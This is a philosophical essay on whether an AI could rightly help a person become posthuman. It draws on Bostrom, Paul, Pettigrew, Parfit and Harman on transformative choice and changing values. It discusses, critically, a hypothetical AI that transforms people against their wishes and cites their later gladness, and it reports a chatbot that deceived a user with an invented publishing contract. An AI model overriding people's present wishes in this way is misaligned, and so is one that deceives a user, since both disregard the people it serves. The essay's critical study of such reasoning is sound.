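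One of the exceptions Bostrom describes is Mr Bloggs, who is so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest preferences, including her wish that he not become posthuman. The change might help him understand more and stay healthy longer, and still be bad for him overall. In a footnote, Bostrom extends the point to commitments a person makes to himself. If Mr Bloggs has a "firm and well-considered desire not to become posthuman", that desire alone could perhaps make the change bad for him. So even on this transhumanist view, the wish to remain human isn't always a mistake, and an AI would have to find out whether Ana is an exception before applying the general thesis to her.

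### The reversal tests

Ana might still be refusing for a bad reason. People often favour an option because they already have it. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they propose two tests for it.

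Suppose Ana says that ten extra healthy years would make her life worse. To apply the reversal test, we ask her about ten fewer. If she says that this would also be worse, she is claiming that the lifespan she happens to expect is better than any slightly longer or shorter one. Few lifespans can be better than those on either side of them, so it would be a coincidence if hers were one. She therefore needs to explain why it is, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The US President's Council on Bioethics faces the same challenge, because it raised doubts about much longer lives but said that it would not favour shorter ones.

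The test only shifts the burden of proof, and people can sometimes meet it. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of doing so:

1. Evolution may have tuned the trait, as it probably tuned the size of the heart relative to the body.
2. Switching may cost more than the improvement is worth.
3. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
4. The change may create different people instead of benefiting those who exist.

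They argue that none of these justifies refusing a safe increase in intelligence. But they accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because buildings, clothes and vehicles suit the heights people have now. Ana can say something similar about her lifespan. If she most wants to live alongside her sister and friends, who will live to about 85, then the best lifespan for her may well be close to theirs. This is no coincidence, because the people she wants to share her life with have ordinary human lifespans. But it gives her no reason to refuse the ten years if her sister is getting them too.

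The double reversal test is harder to answer. Suppose a pollutant in the water supply will lower everyone's memory from 100 points to 90, and a safe gene therapy will permanently raise it by 10. People take the therapy and stay at 100. Years later, the pollutant begins to clear, so everyone's memory will rise to 110 unless people add more poison to the water. Hardly anyone would recommend adding it. But if letting memory rise to 110 is better than holding it at 100, it is hard to see why using the therapy to go from 100 to 110 would have had bad consequences without the pollution. Anyone who refuses the poison has already taken the risks and difficulties of adjustment into account.

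This argument is strong for modest improvements in memory or intelligence, but much weaker for becoming posthuman. Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. The best length for Ana's life is more likely to lie between 40 and 500 years than between 75 and 95. They suggest repeating the pollution story, with a new poison and a new therapy each time, and asking at what point people should refuse to go further. But as with the thirty steps, people in the later rounds will already have changed, so we can't simply treat their answers as Ana's. Suppose the last poison is clearing and Ana will soon think in ways her sister can't follow. If Ana took a harmless drug to stay as she was, her choice might be unwise, but it wouldn't be absurd in the way that poisoning the water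 would be.

Both tests also assume that the person is judging which outcome would be better. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although about half should have preferred the other gift, since the gifts were random. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may have grown attached to their gifts, and that this need not be irrational. A student who says that her mug is better than all the others may be making an error, but she may not be making one if she simply wants to keep it.

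Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way to meet the burden of proof and that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than they suppose. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests that the tendency to favour the status quo may have lasting adaptive value. This suggestion doesn't help Ana much, because a habit of caution could have helped her ancestors reproduce without making her own life better.

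### Keeping what already exists

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that status quo bias can survive full information. Economists have found the bias even where people seemed to know as much about the alternative as about the option they had. Calling the preference arbitrary doesn't help to rule it out either. Nebel imagines a genie who could switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would see no reason to refuse, but Nebel thinks this is because driving on the left isn't worth preferring for its own sake. A theory that derives all reasons from people's preferences can't use this explanation to condemn the bias, because on that theory nothing is worth preferring for its own sake. If Ana's good depends only on her informed preferences, then her preference for her present life counts as much as any other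 she would keep once she knew the facts.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason for such a leaning that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. As Nebel states Cohen's principle, we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. In the Book of Job, Job's children die and God later gives him ten more. The new children may be just as lovable, but they don't make up for the loss of the others. Ana may feel the same about her life. She may expect marvellous companions and friendships in the posthuman life and still give it a 2 because she doesn't want to exchange her sister for them.

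Cohen's principle also gives Ana a reply to the reversal test. Either an increase or a decrease in intelligence could damage existing ways of life worth keeping, so she could consistently oppose both. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh the reason to preserve. The refusal to poison the water suggests that they often do, at least for modest gains, though it may partly reflect a reluctance to damage people on purpose.

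Philosophers disagree about whether the principle is just status quo bias. Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu suspect that it is, and Nebel agrees, but he concludes that some status quo bias is rational. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to avoid the charge by basing the reason for keeping a thing directly on some of its features. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel distinguishes three ways to justify the intuition and finds problems with two of them. So philosophers have not settled why existing things should have this priority, though few people would say that Job's new children made up for the ones he lost.

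The principle protects only what is valuable, so it gives Ana no reason to keep her arthritis and little reason to refuse a treatment that leaves everything she values in place. Bostrom points out that people who have learned to enjoy Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. The principle would also apply after the change. Posthuman Ana would have friends and projects of her own, and good reason not to trade them for a human life, however good. This could explain why she would rate going back at 1. Neither Ana need be making a mistake, and under the principle, each has reason to stay as she is.

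### Values that depend on being human

Agar goes further than Cohen. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that humans can rightly value some experiences and ways of living that may have no value for beings of another kind. He accepts moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would cut people off from these goods. If he is right, Ana may be correct as a human that she would lose a great deal, and also correct as a posthuman that she is missing nothing.

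Bostrom considers a similar argument, that becoming posthuman can't be good for a human any more than becoming a rhododendron can be good for a clover. He answers that people differ from plants, because what is good for a person depends partly on what she is interested in, or would be under certain conditions, and not just on how well she functions as a member of her kind. Reasons that apply to Ana as a human may also no longer apply once she is something else. She has a reason to sleep, for example, but this gives her no reason to refuse a change after which she would never need to.

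Some interests don't lapse in this way. If an AI offered to remove Ana's need for sleep, she might accept and never think of it again. If it offered to remove her love for her sister, so that she would no longer miss her, she would probably be appalled. Her love gives her a reason not to become someone who lacks it. Bostrom accepts that individuals have such interests, which he calls categorical, but denies that human nature gives everyone the same ones. This seems right, and it means Agar's claim has to be assessed person by person. Some people may give up growing old as readily as Ana would give up sleep, while others may have the kind of reason to keep it that she has to keep loving her sister.

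The philosopher Bernard Williams explained in the 1970s why such interests matter so much. Many desires are conditional on being alive. Someone who expects to live another year will want food during it, but she doesn't go on living for the food. Other desires, which Williams called categorical, give her a reason to go on living. They often belong to projects that give her life its point, such as bringing up a child or finishing a body of work. In his essay on the Makropulos case, he set two conditions on a future worth wanting. The person who lives it must be the same person who wants it now, and the life must be suitably related to the aims she has now in wanting to survive at all. Ana's posthuman life might meet the first condition and fail the second. She would then have no more reason to look forward to it than to a stranger's happiness.

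One objection to Williams is that people often outlive their projects and find new ones. A dancer who retires at 40 may become a contented teacher and be glad she carried on. But the dancer had to stop, whereas Ana would be giving up projects she could continue. Bostrom replies more convincingly that most projects don't require anyone to remain human. A posthuman could finish Ana's novel, probably write it better, and keep her promises more reliably. Williams's condition is a reason against the change only if the aims that matter most to Ana require a human life, as growing old with her sister would.

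### Can an unknown good be a reason?

Vaccari attacks the transhumanist side more directly. He argues that the benefits of posthuman life can be a reason to pursue it only if people can understand those benefits and widely share the values behind them, and he thinks neither condition is met. In his view, the posthuman future would result from countless separate choices by people who want different things, so nobody can say what they would be agreeing to. Agar similarly compares Bostrom to someone ready to buy a house without seeing it.

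Vaccari also denies that greater capacities reliably make people better off. A child whose parents gave her a genius for mathematics might prefer to drink beer and watch soap operas. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who could have used her great empathy to be a kind social worker but instead uses it to sell non-existent properties to vulnerable pensioners. The benefit depends on how people use their capacities, which depends on their character and circumstances.

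The best reply uses claims Bostrom had already made. He says only that greater capacities would normally add to a life, as health and money do, and he notes that having money could get someone robbed and murdered. Cynthia's case doesn't count against empathy, just as the robbery wouldn't count against money. His thesis is about what could be good for individuals, so it doesn't require everyone to share the same values or anyone to predict the future of the species. An unknown can also be a reason to investigate. The valley tribe doesn't know what lies beyond the ridge, but it would be sensible to send someone to find out.

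This reply succeeds against Vaccari's demand for universally shared values. It is less successful on unknown goods, because a reason to send a scout isn't a reason to move the whole village. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom himself thinks that careful exploration in small steps may be indispensable for people to learn what they would be willing to sacrifice. The AI's forecast of a 50 removes some of Ana's uncertainty, but if the AI can't describe the good things in that life in a way she understands, she has only the sage's report that the land looks promising.

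### Would it still be Ana?

We have so far assumed that Ana would survive the change. If she would not, she can't gain from it. Joe Bloggs might agree that Joseph Haydn had a better life than his. But if becoming Haydn meant losing all his memories, goals and character, Bloggs would no longer exist to enjoy that life.

Bostrom replies that becoming posthuman need not be like this, since a person could keep her memories, her goals and much of her personality while gaining new abilities. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when all of these conditions hold:

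- The change adds capacities without taking any away.
- It happens gradually.
- The person freely and competently chooses each step.
- She can still use her old capacities from time to time.
- She keeps her memories and many of her basic desires.
- She keeps many of her relationships.
- The change fits her life story and her idea of herself.

An AI that changed Ana overnight against her will would violate at least two of these conditions, and probably the last as well. The case for her survival is therefore weaker when someone imposes the change on her. This doesn't prove that she would cease to exist, because Bostrom thinks a change could preserve enough of a person without meeting every condition.

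Very long life raises the same worry even if nothing else changes. Walter Glannon argues that no one could remain the same person over 200 years or more, because memories and intentions don't extend that far. Bostrom answers that people can plan projects lasting centuries and that better memory would solve the rest. He adds that, on Glannon's view, it would be bad for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children don't plan decades ahead.

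He uses the example of childhood against the identity objection in general. Growing up transforms a person's mind about as thoroughly as anything could, and we don't regard it as a death or a misfortune. If people normally went on to become posthuman, he says, we would pity those who failed to. This is a good argument that a person can survive great change, but a weaker argument that the change would benefit Ana. Small children have few settled projects to lose, and they need to grow up to be able to look after themselves. Ana already has an adult life that works. If an adult's personality changed as much as a child's does, so that she lost interest in her husband and her work, she might well survive, but her family would be right to worry.

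Bostrom also suggests that people may care about more than survival in the strict sense. Ana might be satisfied if some parts of her lived on and flourished in a being who was no longer her. She could choose this as a parent might make sacrifices for a child, but an AI that made the choice for her could not claim to be acting for her good.

### Forecasts and attachments

People who say they want to remain human may be making a prediction, expressing an attachment, or both. If Ana refuses because she thinks that she would be bored by the age of 150, that posthumans can't love or that the operation would probably kill her, her wish is based on a prediction that evidence could show to be wrong. All the objections on Bostrom's levels 0, 1 and 2 are based on predictions, as are many on level 3. Some survey answers probably are too. In a survey that Bostrom cites, 27% of respondents said they would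 like to live to 100 or beyond when asked to answer from their own expectations of old age. When later asked to imagine that they could live that long by giving up smoking and alcohol, eating carefully, exercising and avoiding stress, 64% said it would be worth it.

If Ana refuses to become posthuman because she wants to grow old with her sister, she can accept every forecast about how good posthuman life would be and still not want it. Evidence about her sister could still give her a reason to reconsider. She might discover that her sister has secretly longed to become posthuman for years, and then the same attachment would give her a reason to change. Or she might learn that her sister has been stealing from her, which might weaken the attachment. But evidence that she could have better company elsewhere would not show that she was wrong to love her sister.

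Most people's wishes will be mixed, and they may not know in what proportion. An AI could help Ana find out by asking whether she would still refuse the change if all her fears about posthuman life were unfounded. If she would no longer refuse, she has been relying on forecasts, and the AI should show her the evidence. If she would still refuse, the AI can ask what she would be sorry to lose and whether the change could preserve it.

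The prediction that Ana would be glad afterwards can correct only some of her reasons for refusing. If she refuses because she expects to be miserable as a posthuman, the forecast of a 50 is good evidence that she is wrong. If she refuses because she is attached to her sister, she may accept that she would be happy and no longer miss her sister, but count no longer missing her as part of what she would lose.

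## How can anyone choose a change that will alter what they value?

To choose between human and posthuman life, Ana has to decide whether to judge them by the values she has now, the values she would have after becoming posthuman, or some mixture. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it assumes she has only one set of values.

### One set of values

Economists and philosophers usually model rational choice with expected utility theory. A person gives each possible outcome of an option a utility, a number that represents how much she values it. She multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

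Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Carrying it is a nuisance, so she gives a walk with the umbrella a 6 whatever the weather. Without it, she gives a dry walk a 10 and a wet one a 0. If rain is 30% likely, leaving the umbrella at home averages 7, so she should leave it. If rain is 50% likely, leaving it averages 5, so she should take it. This method works because Ana will hate being soaked in the afternoon as much as she hated the idea in the morning.

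Some choices can change the values we use to judge them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. Becoming a parent would leave him less time with his friends, which he valued. But he had watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more. Parenthood therefore looked worse by his current values than it would by the values he might acquire.

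Two of his invented cases suggest opposite answers about whether to consult present or later values. Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of terrifying rides when he is ninety, in return for an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be odd to buy it because he likes thrills now. He apparently needs to consult his later values. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she wouldn't swap it for any other. It would still be terrible advice to tell her to go ahead because she will be glad, so she apparently needs to consult her present values.

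In other cases, every option leads to regret. If Pettigrew's Cheragh writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), which Pettigrew considers the closest work to his own, has a related example about someone considering marriage. Ana, by contrast, will be content with either option, so she can't use regret to rule one out.

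### Big decisions

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests that decision theory applies only to middle-sized, ordinary decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. In an earlier essay, *Opting*, she described big decisions as ones that transform the person who makes them. She contrasted opting, her word for facing such a decision, with converting and drifting.

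In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) treats opting, converting and drifting as different ways of entering a new life. A person who opts confronts a change she can't easily reverse, aware of the life she is giving up. On Ji's reading, a person who converts takes on new values under pressure that overrides her judgement, and a person who drifts enters the new life through inertia, one small commitment at a time.

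Ana could decide to become posthuman after thinking it over, an AI could make her posthuman while she objected, or she could become posthuman by accepting thirty helpful upgrades without ever asking where they were leading. Ji notes that people can be happy or miserable whether they chose their life or drifted into it. The forecast of a 50 might be equally accurate in all three cases, so Ana can't use it to tell whether she is deciding or drifting.

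### Becoming a vampire

L. A. Paul made the problem famous with her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, although Ullmann-Margalit had identified it earlier (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes the standards you judge it by.

Paul's best-known example is becoming a vampire. You can't know in advance what it would be like. People who have done it might recommend it warmly, but they are judging with a vampire's tastes and can't go back, so their enthusiasm may show only that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks that having a child, converting to a religion and altering one's physical or mental capacities have the same structure.

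Either feature can occur without the other. Nobody can know what durian fruit tastes like without trying it, but trying it hardly changes anyone's values. Erik will lose his taste for thrills even though he knows what a rollercoaster is like.

Ana's change would have both features, and the AI's forecast helps with only one of them. Pettigrew points out that to calculate an expected utility, a person needs to know how much she would value an outcome, not what it would be like. If the forecast is right, Ana knows that her later self would rate posthuman life at 50, even though she can't imagine living it. But even with a perfect forecast, she wouldn't know whether that rating should count. Paul asks which preferences should concern you most: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

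### Choosing for the sake of discovery

Paul wants to keep decision theory. She proposes that people facing a transformative choice ask how much they want to find out what the experience is like, instead of estimating how good it will be. Someone deciding whether to try durian would then compare discovering its taste with never discovering it, without considering whether the taste is pleasant.

Pettigrew objects that this only ignores the difficulty. If what an experience is like affects how much the outcome is worth, it still does when nobody can know it in advance. One could just as well avoid the problem of missing information by considering only the moral value of parenthood, or only its beauty.

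The proposal has one advantage for Ana, which is that she can be curious about posthuman life now and act on that curiosity without guessing at anyone else's tastes. But finding out what that life is like would be just as much of a discovery if the AI predicted that she would rate it at −50, and going ahead out of curiosity after hearing that would be reckless. The proposal also leaves out her sister, whom she already knows a great deal about.

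### Asking people who have already changed

Pettigrew and several other philosophers would treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. In Pettigrew's invented figures, 10% of parents rate being a parent at 10, 60% rate it at 3 and 30% rate it at −12. Someone with no better information can use these percentages as the probabilities that she would give each rating. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or −0.8, and she should choose it only if she rates staying childless lower than that.

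Paul replies that a person who decided this way would be alienated from her own choice and would face "a future determined by Big Data". Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about what she herself would value, so she is still consulting her own values, though indirectly. This is quite different from adopting the majority's moral views because she can't make up her mind.

Another objection, from the philosopher Sarah Moss, is that such probabilities don't amount to knowledge and so can't give anyone a reason to act. A prospective parent belongs to many groups at once, such as adoptive parents or parents with family nearby, and the probabilities may differ for each group. Pettigrew argues that this problem arises for other choices too. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of patients in trials can't rule out that a particular patient belongs to a group with worse odds.

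Ana should take Moss's worry more seriously than most prospective parents need to. The first posthumans would probably be people who had wanted to change, so their ratings would be a poor guide for Ana, who doesn't. More ratings from such people wouldn't fix this. To forecast a 50 for Ana, an AI would need evidence about people who had changed reluctantly, or an extremely good model of her.

Ana may not need to rely entirely on testimony. In a review of Paul's book, Bykvist suggested that parts of a transformative experience may be comparable to experiences a person already knows. Ana knows what it is like to recover from an illness, or to follow a conversation that was once too difficult for her.

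McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, raise the more basic question of whether people facing such choices have any preferences to decide with. If Ana made up her 2 when asked, it deserves less respect than a judgement she has held and defended for years.

### Adding up the selves

Even if all the ratings are reliable, Ana still has two sets of them. Pettigrew proposes treating her as a group. In a later blog post, he describes himself as a corporate entity, a collection of selves with different values who together make up one person. The group's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that add up to one.

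His main example is Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her council's conservation service. She rates conservation work at 5 and still would if she took that job. She rates police work at 3 now, but joining the police would make her value conformity more, and she would then rate police work at 10. If her present self has weight *w*, her future self has weight 1 − *w*, and her past selves have none, then conservation scores 5 and police work scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*). She should join the police if *w* is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

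The calculation for Ana has the same form, with *w* as the weight on her earlier self:

- Staying human: 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10
- Changing: 2*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 − 48*w*

Changing wins if *w* is below 40/48, or about 0.83. With equal weights, it scores 26.

This calculation leaves out the rating of 1 that posthuman Ana would give to a human life, because if Ana stays human, there is no posthuman Ana to be disappointed. Each option's score comes only from the selves who would exist if Ana chose it.

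An AI that maximises the ratings Ana will give after the change in effect sets *w* to 0. According to *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022), Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly worry that people may approve of a government's nudge only because it has changed their values.

### Is a 50 worth five times as much as a 10?

Suppose we rescale posthuman Ana's ratings so that her 50 becomes a 5. Changing would then score 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 − 3*w*. This is at most 5, so staying human wins whatever the weights.

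This can happen without any change in posthuman Ana. Utilities are like temperatures, which we can write in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of one self's utilities by the same positive number, or add the same number to all of them, her choices stay the same. So we can't tell from posthuman Ana's choices alone whether to write 50 or 5. We have to know how strongly she values her life compared with how strongly Ana values hers now.

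| Later Ana's rating of posthuman life, on earlier Ana's scale | Changing wins if *w* is below |
|---|---|
| 5 | never |
| 12 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.83 |
| 500 | 0.98 |

If the later self's rating is high enough, the calculation favors changing unless the earlier self's rating gets almost all the weight. An AI that could turn people into beings with extremely intense desires could use this calculation to justify doing so to nearly anyone.

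Pettigrew thinks the strength of a desire is a real psychological quantity. People with stronger desires feel more hope and more disappointment, and they take bigger risks to get what they want. Harsanyi gives the example of a person who risks his life to escape a despotic government that had tried to keep him out of university. We can infer that he values an education very highly. But the risk shows how much he values an education compared with the other things he wants, not whether he values it more than someone else does.

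Pettigrew considers several ways of putting two selves on the same scale. One, from Harsanyi, is to imagine being each of them and rank their situations. This might work for friends, but Paul's point is that Ana can't put herself in her later self's place.

Another way is to give everyone's worst possible outcome a 0 and their best a 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrifying tortures. Each new horror becomes his 0, which raises his score for a lemon ice cream, although he doesn't want the ice cream any more than before. Posthuman Ana could probably conceive of far better and worse things than any human can, so the rule would alter her ratings for reasons unrelated to how much she likes her life.

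We could also try to match the two selves' scales by finding something both value equally. Aneri may say that joining the police hasn't changed how much she values chocolate ice cream. But Pettigrew argues that she can't use this to match the scales, because the complete outcome is always eating ice cream as a police officer or as a conservation officer, and her view of both has changed. Likewise, Ana would always be eating it as a human or as a posthuman.

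His own method asks people only to compare differences. Suppose Ana now rates a life of constant pain at −38, which is 48 points below her human life, and her human life with a duller job at 7, which is 3 points below. After the change, she might judge that her regard for posthuman life has risen by as much as the first gap, so her rating has gone from 2 to 50. Or she might judge that it has risen only by as much as the second, so her rating has gone from 2 to 5. A similar comparison for another outcome would fix the rest of her scale.

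This gives a fairly intuitive test. Ana used to prefer human life to posthuman life by 8 points, so changing can come out better under some weighting only if her regard for posthuman life rises by more than 8 points.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. It probably is for Aneri, who will remember what she used to think of police work. It is less clear for posthuman Ana, who might remember that she rated a life of constant pain at −38 but no longer have any sense of how bad that seemed. Ana also has to choose before anyone can make the comparison, so she would have to rely on the AI to predict it as well.

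### Who sets the weights?

Even with a common scale, somebody has to choose *w*. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that Pettigrew places no rational limits on the weights except that they add up to one, though he thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit, Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who are psychologically close to the present one, for example because they share its memories and values. He also gives some weight to past selves if we now justly benefit from their sacrifices, but this leaves open whether a person's abandoned wishes count in other cases.

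Burri tests the idea of closeness on a pair of cases. Pettigrew's Fernando can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension to effective charities, although he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. His present values are closer to him, so he should make the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it also allows so much else that Burri concludes it offers limited practical guidance. She doubts that any decision theory could do much better.

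For Ana, closeness probably favours staying human. If posthuman Ana had forgotten most of her human life and cared about quite different things, she might get a weight of only 0.1, and changing would score 6.8, against 10 for staying human. But if every year of Ana's life counts equally, and she changes at 40 and lives to 500, her human years get 8% of the weight and changing scores about 46. Pettigrew's theory allows both ways of choosing the weights.

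Closeness also depends on how quickly she changes. If she became posthuman overnight, her later self might be almost a stranger and get very little weight. If she changed in thirty steps, the self after each step would be much like the one before and get a lot of weight. A rule based on closeness could forbid the overnight change but allow each of the thirty steps.

### Choosing by present values

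One could always set *w* at 1, so that only Ana's present values count, instead of choosing weights case by case. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, a paper on radical enhancement, finds it plausible that people can only act on the desires and values they have now. He is arguing partly against Ted Chu, who wants humanity to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt this goal unless it serves values they already have, and he doubts that any goal could have authority over people regardless of what they want. Ana could ask her AI the same question about the posthuman values she doesn't yet have.

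Even on this view, Erik has a reason to turn down the trip. Although he likes terrifying rides now, he presumably wants to enjoy himself, and he knows that at ninety he wouldn't. In general, people care now about whether they will get what they want later, and a defender of present values can count that concern among them. Ana can count it too, but she then has to decide how much to care about what her posthuman self would want, which is much the same problem as choosing *w*.

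Blackford thinks people can make transformative choices because their present values are partly open to change. People regularly have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that their priorities will shift. Often they want to acquire the values that suit the role. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and Blackford finds something like it in children who want to grow up.

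Blackford accepts that Ana would have to see the change as bad if her present values included keeping those values. He doubts that everyone values keeping their present values, or even that most of his readers do. But a person can be open to some changes and not others. Ana might give up her need for sleep but not her love for her sister.

Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown", even for people more open than Ana, because it would change their values and nobody has yet been through it. A medical student can talk to doctors and learn roughly what to expect, whereas the first posthumans would have no role models or self-help books. He compares them to a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", though their trip would be much more dangerous. He therefore recommends beginning with moderate enhancements and pausing for "successive stocktakes, decision points, and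 iterations".

This is sensible advice for Ana, because she could stop before she had lost much, and the people ahead of her would become the role models she now lacks. But her values may shift, as in Bostrom's story, until she approves of every further step. She could guard against this by writing down at the start what would count as going too far, such as losing interest in her sister, and asking a friend who isn't changing to check.

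One of Blackford's own examples shows a drawback of relying on present values. If our ancestors had foreseen that their descendants would drop many sexual taboos, they might have prevented it. Many people now are glad they didn't, but by the ancestors' own values, preventing it would have been the right choice. Anyone who thinks only present values count has to accept this, and also that our descendants might have been glad of some of the changes we would now prevent.

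### What a forecast can hide

Ji argues that AI systems can make the uncertainty in these choices look like ordinary risk. Ana needs to know little more than the chance of rain to decide about the umbrella. When someone is choosing a new life, a model might estimate her chances of getting a job or recovering her health, but it can't determine what becoming the person who lives that life would mean for her. A score or ranking from the system can make the choice look more settled than it is.

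The examples in the paper are weaker than the argument because neither depends on a change in what the person values. One is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poems. Over several months a chatbot praised his poems, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent, but the meeting never happened. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The chatbot had misled him about plain facts. The other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler work that junior programmers do. She mostly faces uncertainty about the job market.

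Ana's case shows that a score can hide assumptions as well as uncertainty. Suppose her AI reports that changing scores 26 and staying human scores 10. Even if it predicted her ratings perfectly, it got 26 by averaging present Ana's rating of 2 with posthuman Ana's rating of 50. This gives her two selves equal weight and assumes that a point is worth the same on both their scales. If her present self has a weight of 0.9, changing scores 6.8. If the weights stay equal but posthuman Ana's 50 is worth only 5 on present Ana's scale, changing scores 3.5.

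Ji proposes a norm of "existential honesty", which would require AI systems to disclose what they can't know, what values they presuppose and which alternatives they make less visible. Ana's AI would have to give her all three scores and explain why they differ. She could then see that it recommended the change only because of how it weighted and scaled her two selves, and she could dispute those choices without doubting its forecast.

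## Does approval after a change justify it?

An AI could try to use the argument from later approval to avoid weighing Ana's present values against her later ones. Suppose it has already made 1,000 people posthuman against their wishes, and 970 of them are now glad. These people have lived as both humans and posthumans, while Ana has lived only as a human. The AI concludes that the change was good for nearly all of the 1,000 and would probably be good for her.

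Suppose a researcher then interviews 1,000 similar people whom the AI left alone, and 970 of them are glad to be human still. If being glad shows that the changed people got the better life, it must show the same about the people who stayed human. Both can't be true, because the two groups started out alike. Ana, too, will be glad of whichever life she ends up with, so we can't tell from her approval alone which life is better for her.

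### Mild and strong gladness

When someone would approve of either outcome afterward, the strength of the approval might decide between them. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. He would never regret either choice. If the preference he ends up with decided which evening was better, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. So Parfit also counts the preference he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play gives him the better evening.

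Ana would prefer human life by 8 points if she were left alone, and posthuman life by 49 points if she were changed. If a point means the same on both scales, Parfit's reasoning supports the change.

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives a case in which how glad someone would be about each choice is a bad guide to which one to make. Mary has four children and a career, and she is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If she doesn't have the child, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she does, she will love the child so much that she can't bear the thought of the child not existing. She will be more glad of her choice if she has the child, but Harman thinks she shouldn't have it.

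Harman discusses what Mary should do, and Parfit discusses what is best for the person choosing, so the two cases don't directly conflict. But Mary would be worse off with a fifth child and still be gladder. This is probably because a new child gives her a new attachment, whereas an evening with *King Lear* leaves the reader's attachments much as they were. Posthuman Ana would have new friends and projects, so her 49 points might mean that her life had improved a great deal, or only that she had become very attached to it.

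### When "I'll be glad I did it" is good reasoning

People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later be glad they did. Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. This is good reasoning, but it would be bad if she were considering a drug that would make her delighted with terrible decisions, or an expedition on which misleading evidence would convince her that she had made an important discovery. In those cases, her later gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on a mistake.

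Harman is interested in cases where the later preference is reasonable and the person has no false beliefs about her situation. In one, a fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she will love the child and won't wish she had waited. But she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

In Harman's other main case, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, and they will love him as he is and be glad they didn't change him. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway. She assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, an assumption the fourteen-year-old's case doesn't need. She acknowledges that this assumption is controversial, and some deaf people say that attempts to cure deafness devalue them.

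The faulty reasoning in both cases seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position then to know or evaluate the facts, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is fairly plausible. If you know that you will have good reason tomorrow to believe that a bridge is unsafe, you should probably believe it today. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that can change. The mother has a reason to prefer that her child exists because she loves him, but the fourteen-year-old doesn't love him yet.

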